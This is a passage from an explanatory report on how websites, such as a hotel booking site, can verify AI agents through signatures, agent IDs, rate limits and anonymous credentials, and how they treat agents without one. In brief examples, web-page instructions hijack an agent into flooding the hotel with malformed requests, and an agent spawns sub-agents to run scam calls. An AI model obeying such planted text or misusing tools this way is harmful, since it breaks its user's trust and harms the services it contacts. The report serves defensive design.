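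Old software is another cause. Each AP2 mandate contains a version number, which has to match exactly. If the hotel moves to a new, incompatible version before the agent's platform does, it will refuse the platform's older mandates even though their signatures are correct. Two companies with up-to-date software could also reject each other's messages if they follow different parts of the AP2 text. UCP's documentation points out that one part of AP2 0.2 forbids merchants from signing checkouts with a common type of signature called Ed25519, while another part permits it in some cases.

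Intermediaries also break signatures, as mailing lists do in email. A mandate may pass through the agent's platform, the hotel, a payment processor and a card network, and each may store the text in a slightly different form. UCP avoids most of these failures by converting the text to a standard form before anyone signs or checks it. But the signature still fails if one company's software drops a field it doesn't recognise. With Visa's method, a proxy can also strip the headers that hold the signature.

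UCP gives merchants separate error codes for several of these cases, so they don't have to record them all as "unsigned". The explanations in the table are examples and not part of the protocol.

| Error in the hotel's log | Possible innocent cause | Evidence that would point to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No mandate, although both sides had agreed to use AP2 | A software update skipped a step | The platform has no record of the session |
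| No key in the platform's profile | The operator forgot to publish it | The operator denies running the agent |
| Mandate expired | The agent was slow | Someone has already used the mandate for another purchase |
| Signature invalid | An intermediary dropped a field | The content differs from the platform's copy in the price or the payee |
| Mandate belongs to a different checkout | The guest changed the dates | The other checkout belongs to a different customer |

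An investigator can learn more by comparing logs from both ends. If the platform's log shows that it sent a signed mandate but the hotel's log shows that none arrived, something between them probably removed it. Faults also tend to affect many agents at once. If hundreds of agents stop signing a minute after a certificate expires or an update goes out, they almost certainly have the same technical problem. A single unsigned call from a program that has never signed and isn't on the company's list of registered agents is more likely to come from an unapproved agent. Even then, an employee may have started a new agent without registering it.

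In a company that uses SPIFFE, the investigator can look up which program ran on the machine at the time, which account it ran under, and when SPIRE last issued it a certificate. An approved agent will have a history of valid certificates up to the fault, while an unapproved one will have no entry if the records are complete.

The log in Nguyen and Husain's simulation wouldn't be enough to tell faults from unapproved agents. It records only the actions the system allowed, so a request refused for lack of a key leaves no entry. An operator can use it to detect a change to an earlier entry but not the deletion of the most recent ones, because nothing records how long the log should be. The operator would also have to log refusals and keep a copy of the log where the agents can't alter it.

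## Proposals for agent IDs and their treatment of agents without one

A payment scheme can require a signature from every agent because agents must accept its terms to join. The Lisbon hotel's website, however, is open to anyone, including agents whose operators belong to no scheme. Since 2024, researchers and standards bodies have proposed general ID systems that could cover such agents. The proposals differ widely on how a website should treat an agent without an ID, and some leave the question open.

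### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history of interaction, so 500 travellers using the same booking agent create at least 500 instances. Each ID combines a unique identifier with attributes, which are useful facts about the instance or links to them. Attributes might include the company that runs the agent, its safety documentation, past incidents and any other agents it has created. An aircraft's tail number works similarly, because it leads to that aircraft's maintenance records.

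Such specific IDs help when a single instance goes wrong. Suppose hidden instructions on a web page make one traveller's agent flood the hotel with malformed requests. The hotel can report that instance to the company running it, which can shut it down without affecting other travellers. Links between IDs help when agents create other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent starts several sub-agents through different companies to make scam phone calls, and investigators follow the links back to the user. But a user could avoid some of these links by manually copying the text of one session into a new one.

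Before the hotel can rely on an ID, four conditions have to hold:

1. **The ID arrives as its author created it.** An encrypted connection protects it on the way.
2. **The named author really created it.** The author can sign the ID to prove this.
3. **The ID belongs to the agent that presents it.** Otherwise an attacker could attach someone else's genuine ID to their own agent. To prevent this, software can cryptographically bind the ID to what the agent sends.
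4. **The hotel trusts the author.**

Existing technology can largely meet the first three conditions, while the fourth requires judgement and the paper leaves it aside. An ID that meets all four can still contain mistakes. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system's safety, so an ID that correctly linked to that document would have given outdated information.

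### Admit agents without an ID, but slow them down

In the same paper, Chan and colleagues say that services through which agents can do a lot of harm, such as those that move money, could limit how fast an agent without an ID may act but should still let it in. This mild response suits the early stage of any ID system, when a missing ID carries almost no information. A rate limit caps the damage without requiring the service to decide whether the agent is honest.

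If the hotel sets the limit at a human pace, it doesn't have to tell agents from people. Suppose it allows any visitor without an ID three bookings an hour. Hardly any guest would notice, but a fraudster testing 600 stolen cards would need 200 hours instead of a few minutes.

Without an ID, the hotel would probably have to count bookings by network address, but a fraudster with 200 addresses could then test all 600 cards in an hour. The hotel could instead set one limit for all visitors without an ID, but the fraudster could use it up and lock out honest guests. Rate limits therefore work better against faulty agents and small-scale abuse than against a well-equipped attacker.

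The paper allows for stricter rules where the stakes are high. It suggests that a telephone service could demand an ID before giving an agent a line, and that governments could require banks to ask for one before large transactions. But it expresses doubt that a universal requirement would be justified, and recommends limited experiments first. It also warns that too much faith in a flawed ID system could lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to defend themselves.

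They also propose that websites could reward agents with an ID by letting them skip the CAPTCHA, the puzzle or background check that many sites use to keep bots out. Operators would then have a reason to obtain IDs even if websites treated everyone else exactly as before.

### Who answers for an agent, and who vouches for it

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds two things that an ID could carry. The first is identity binding, which means authenticating a person or company and linking them to an agent. The hotel wouldn't have to learn the traveller's name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only if something went wrong, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

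The second is certification, in which an auditor or another party makes signed claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without asking a person. A certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The paper's example is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking anything. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without. In this report's terms, harmful coverage (b) was higher than legitimate coverage (g), so a missing seal was slight evidence that a site was trustworthy.

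An ID is useful only where others recognise it, and a website that serves people and ordinary software as well as agents can't easily demand one. The 2025 paper proposes an "agent channel", a separate entrance for agents. Nearly everything arriving there would be software, so a hotel's website could require an ID without turning away human guests. To attract agents, it could offer them faster responses and higher limits than on its ordinary pages.

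Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that websites might have little time to introduce agent channels, because agents would soon cope well with pages designed for people. Agents in the 2026 detection studies booked flights on such pages, so an agent channel would now have to be clearly better than the ordinary site to attract them. Fraudsters without an ID could also use the ordinary site, so most requests without an ID in the agent channel would probably come from honest operators who had misconfigured something.

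### How newer proposals treat a missing ID

The strictest advice is still "No signature, no entry", from Loosemore's August 2026 briefing, which adds that a service should refuse unsigned agents politely and give a reason. Agents inside a customer's own browser can get around this rule, so his limits on risky actions apply to every visitor. A service should treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, but not as proof that a person took the action.

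Loosemore's firm, Public Digital, is a consultancy, so its briefing isn't binding. He bases some of his optimism on early payment schemes and says he doesn't know whether the same approach will work for benefits, health or housing. A mistaken refusal would matter more there, because someone applying for housing support usually can't turn to another government the way a traveller can book another hotel.

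The Agent Name Service (ANS) is an open specification for naming agents and verifying their identity. *AI Identity* points out that operators write A2A's Agent Cards themselves, a weakness that ANS addresses. According to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, ANS combines a domain name, a certificate and a transparency log of registrations. An agent at payments.example.com could prove that it holds the right key and that its registration is current. ANS lets each application decide what an agent may do, so it has no general rule for unregistered agents. Its published specifications are still drafts.

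*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a NIST project on agents that organisations use internally, where they have more control over the agents and systems. The first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, though a later one might cover agents that belong to individuals.

The outline, published in February, drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* offered a summary of these comments and invited more, but the centre had yet to publish a project description. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term this page uses for AI.)

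NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, explains why consumers' agents are harder to deal with. A business has little or no control over these agents' identities, and many people give an agent their password, so the business may be unable to tell the agent from its owner. The post concludes that the secure method also has to be the easy one, or people will keep sharing passwords.

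Engineers at the IETF are discussing how to reconstruct what an agent did and on whose authority. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed a working group in May. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a first session in July but held one in San Francisco in November. The agenda limited the session to what such a group should cover and ruled out presentations of technical solutions.

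*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a system in which the user's software, the agent and the service each keep their own records, linked by a shared identifier. If a traveller asked for a cheap flight and received a non-refundable business-class ticket, an auditor could compare the records to find out whether the traveller's agent, the booking agency's or the airline's had made the mistake.

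When evidence about an action is unavailable, Kühlewind and Birkholz treat its absence as a relevant fact that an auditor may want recorded. Their architecture is for investigating actions afterwards, not for blocking them in progress. This approach is sensible when evidence is weak, because an investigator can later check a missing signature against other parties' records. They acknowledge that the method fails if a dishonest service refuses to record what happened.

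| Proposal | Treatment of an agent without an ID | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *IDs for AI Systems* | Admit it, but limit its rate where it could do serious harm | Research proposal, 2024 |
| *Know Your Agent* | Refuse it if it declares itself an agent, and limit risky actions by anyone | Consultancy briefing, August 2026 |
| Agent Name Service | Leave the decision to each application | Draft specifications |
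| NIST's agent identity project | Leave outside agents for a possible later phase | Planning, with comments still open in November 2026 |
| AUDIT architecture | Record the missing evidence for later investigation | Individual draft, expires 11 March 2027 |

### A legal duty to disclose

None of these proposals is law. The closest legal duty is in Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which Chan and colleagues mention in the 2024 paper. If an AI system deals directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the duty's start date.

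An agent that phones the Lisbon hotel's receptionist would fall under this rule. One that only fills in the booking form probably wouldn't, because it deals with a server, not a person. The rule also doesn't require a signature or an ID. The receptionist has to be told that the caller is an AI system, but not which one or who runs it.

If the agent on the phone doesn't identify itself, its provider may have broken the law. But the receptionist can't conclude that the booking is fraudulent, because the provider may have made the same design mistake for every customer. Amazon couldn't infer a shopper's intentions from Comet's missing label for the same reason.

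### Agents with no one to issue an ID

A company that runs agents on its own servers can give each one an ID. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that self-hosted agents, such as those a person runs at home, have no comparable issuer. No participant on the open internet can compel these agents to identify themselves.

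This limits how informative a missing ID can become. Suppose a fifth of honest agents' actions come from self-hosted agents that can't get an ID that websites recognise. Even if all other honest agents have one, at most 80% of honest agents' actions carry a recognised ID. A harmful action is therefore at most five times as likely to lack an ID as an honest one, a likelihood ratio of 5. If 1% of all agents' actions are harmful, at least 95% of the actions without an ID are harmless.

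Owners of self-hosted agents can create keys themselves. *AgentDID* (2026) proposes that agents manage their own identities and authenticate one another without a central intermediary. The hotel could then recognise an agent it had dealt with before. But on a first visit, nobody would have vouched for the agent, so its owner would be in the position of the newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model.

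A free, automated issuer could help more. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest one modelled on Let's Encrypt, the free certificate authority for websites, that would work with the software people use to run their own agents. Honest owners could then get an ID easily, but so could fraudsters. The table assumes that 1% of all agents' actions are harmful.

| Honest actions without an ID | Harmful actions with an ID | Likelihood ratio of absence | Share of actions without an ID that are harmful |
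|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 5 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 0% | 20 | 17% |
| 5% | 75% | 5 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 90% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 9.2% |

The first row describes the situation before free IDs, if no harmful agent has one. If free IDs reduce the share of honest actions without an ID to 5% and fraudsters ignore them, a missing ID becomes four times as informative. If fraudsters obtain IDs for three quarters of their actions, the gain disappears, and if they obtain IDs for more, a missing ID is weaker evidence than before. Phishing sites readily adopted free certificates, so the lower rows seem more realistic than the second.

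Free IDs would still ease Dye's problem of telling owners who can't get an ID from those who are reluctant to. If any owner could get a free ID in a minute, fewer agents would lack one because their owners couldn't get it, although some owners would still not know about IDs or would prefer to stay unidentified.

An automated issuer could also confirm little more than that someone holds a key or controls a domain. The owner of a self-hosted agent can change its model or instructions a minute after the ID is issued. Nguyen and Husain note that existing identity systems serve computers, people and applications, while an agent's behaviour depends on the model and instructions it is using at the time. A free ID for a self-hosted agent would therefore consist mostly of an identifier, with few attributes the hotel could trust.

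Local agents often run under their owner's account with the owner's permissions, as NIST notes in its blog post, so many self-hosted agents will never show up as agents without an ID.

### Proving authorisation without revealing identity

Some operators could get an ID but don't want websites to know who they are. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, describe a way for an agent to prove that it meets certain conditions without identifying itself. Suppose the operator of a price-comparison agent wants to look up rooms at the Lisbon hotel:

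1. The operator registers with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor checks whether the operator meets its published policy, for instance by being a registered company, owning a domain or paying $100.
2. The anchor gives the agent a signed endorsement, which it can use with any number of websites.
3. On its first visit, the agent sends the hotel a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the hotel that the agent holds a valid endorsement from that anchor without showing it the endorsement.
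4. The proof contains a code derived for this website and this period of time. If the agent tries to use the same endorsement again during the period, the code will be the same, and the hotel can refuse.
5. The hotel, or a service working for it, issues the agent an anonymous credential with a usage limit. All agents from the same anchor get the same limit.
6. The agent uses the credential for its later requests. Once it has reached the limit, the hotel can block it.

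The fifth step saves computing power, because a general zero-knowledge proof is expensive and the agent would otherwise need one for every request.

The hotel learns only that some agent approved by the anchor is visiting. It can't use the credential to identify the agent or link two of its visits. Even the anchor can't connect the endorsement it issued with the visit. But network addresses and browser characteristics may still identify the agent, and a dishonest anchor could track customers by using a different key for each one. Friedman and Resnick proposed a similar arrangement in 1999, with one untraceable identifier per person for each setting.

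The scheme partly solves the rate-limit problem because the hotel can count requests by credential instead of by network address. An operator who wants ten times the limit needs ten endorsements, which would cost $1,000 at $100 each. If registration is free and the anchor checks little, the limit barely restricts operators. Two operators can also share their endorsements, as long as they visit different websites.

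An anonymous credential also weakens one good reason for not signing, which is that the hotel might show a price checker different rates. The hotel can't distinguish this price checker from the anchor's other customers. It could still show all agents different prices from people, which Rescorla and Barnes list among the uses their scheme supports.

In return, the hotel gives up the ability to keep a list of individual agents to admit or block, audit an agent's conduct, or build a reputation for it. The anchor does those tasks instead. Some attacks, such as trying out stolen passwords, become harder to detect. A hijacked agent would also keep its valid credential, and the hotel couldn't warn the operator because it wouldn't know who that was.

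An operator that no anchor accepts is still left out. Rescorla and Barnes would like agents to need only a few endorsements. This is easiest if there are few anchors, but those anchors could then decide who has access to much of the web. They suggest that websites could instead agree on a few common policies that many anchors apply, as certificate authorities do.

The proposal is an early individual draft that expires on 20 January 2027. According to the draft, nobody has yet analysed its security in depth. Websites don't currently ask for an anonymous credential, so a missing one isn't evidence of anything.

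### Privacy, exclusion and accountability

The case for identifying agents is strongest when something goes wrong. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of an agent that exceeds its user's travel budget. To decide who should pay, someone has to know which parties were involved, what authority each had and what each did. But Flanagan notes that a hotel can establish that an agent has authority to act without knowing who gave it that authority.

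If an agent used the same ID everywhere, websites could combine their records about its user. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, fits a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An ordinary browsing history might reveal the destination, but the agent's instructions would also reveal the reasons. The 2024 paper compares this kind of tracking with cookies and warns that companies might rank users by their agents' records and unfairly deny some of them service.

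Technical measures can reduce this risk. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest giving each service a different identifier, so that the hotel and the airline can't match their records, or using encryption that only a chosen auditor can undo. An intermediary could hold users' names and keep them from the hotel, but a data breach or a government order could still expose them.

Requiring IDs would also shut out some honest users, especially those who run their own agents. They could switch to a commercial platform, but might have to give that company information they had kept on their own computers.

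How much the hotel needs to know depends on what the agent is doing. When an agent searches prices, the hotel mainly needs protection from excessive traffic, which a rate limit or an anonymous credential can provide. For a booking, the hotel already asks for the guest's name and a means of payment, so it usually knows whom to contact about an unpaid bill. The agent's ID would mainly help if the guest denied authorising the booking, and an intermediary could keep the record linking the agent to the guest until a dispute of that kind arose.
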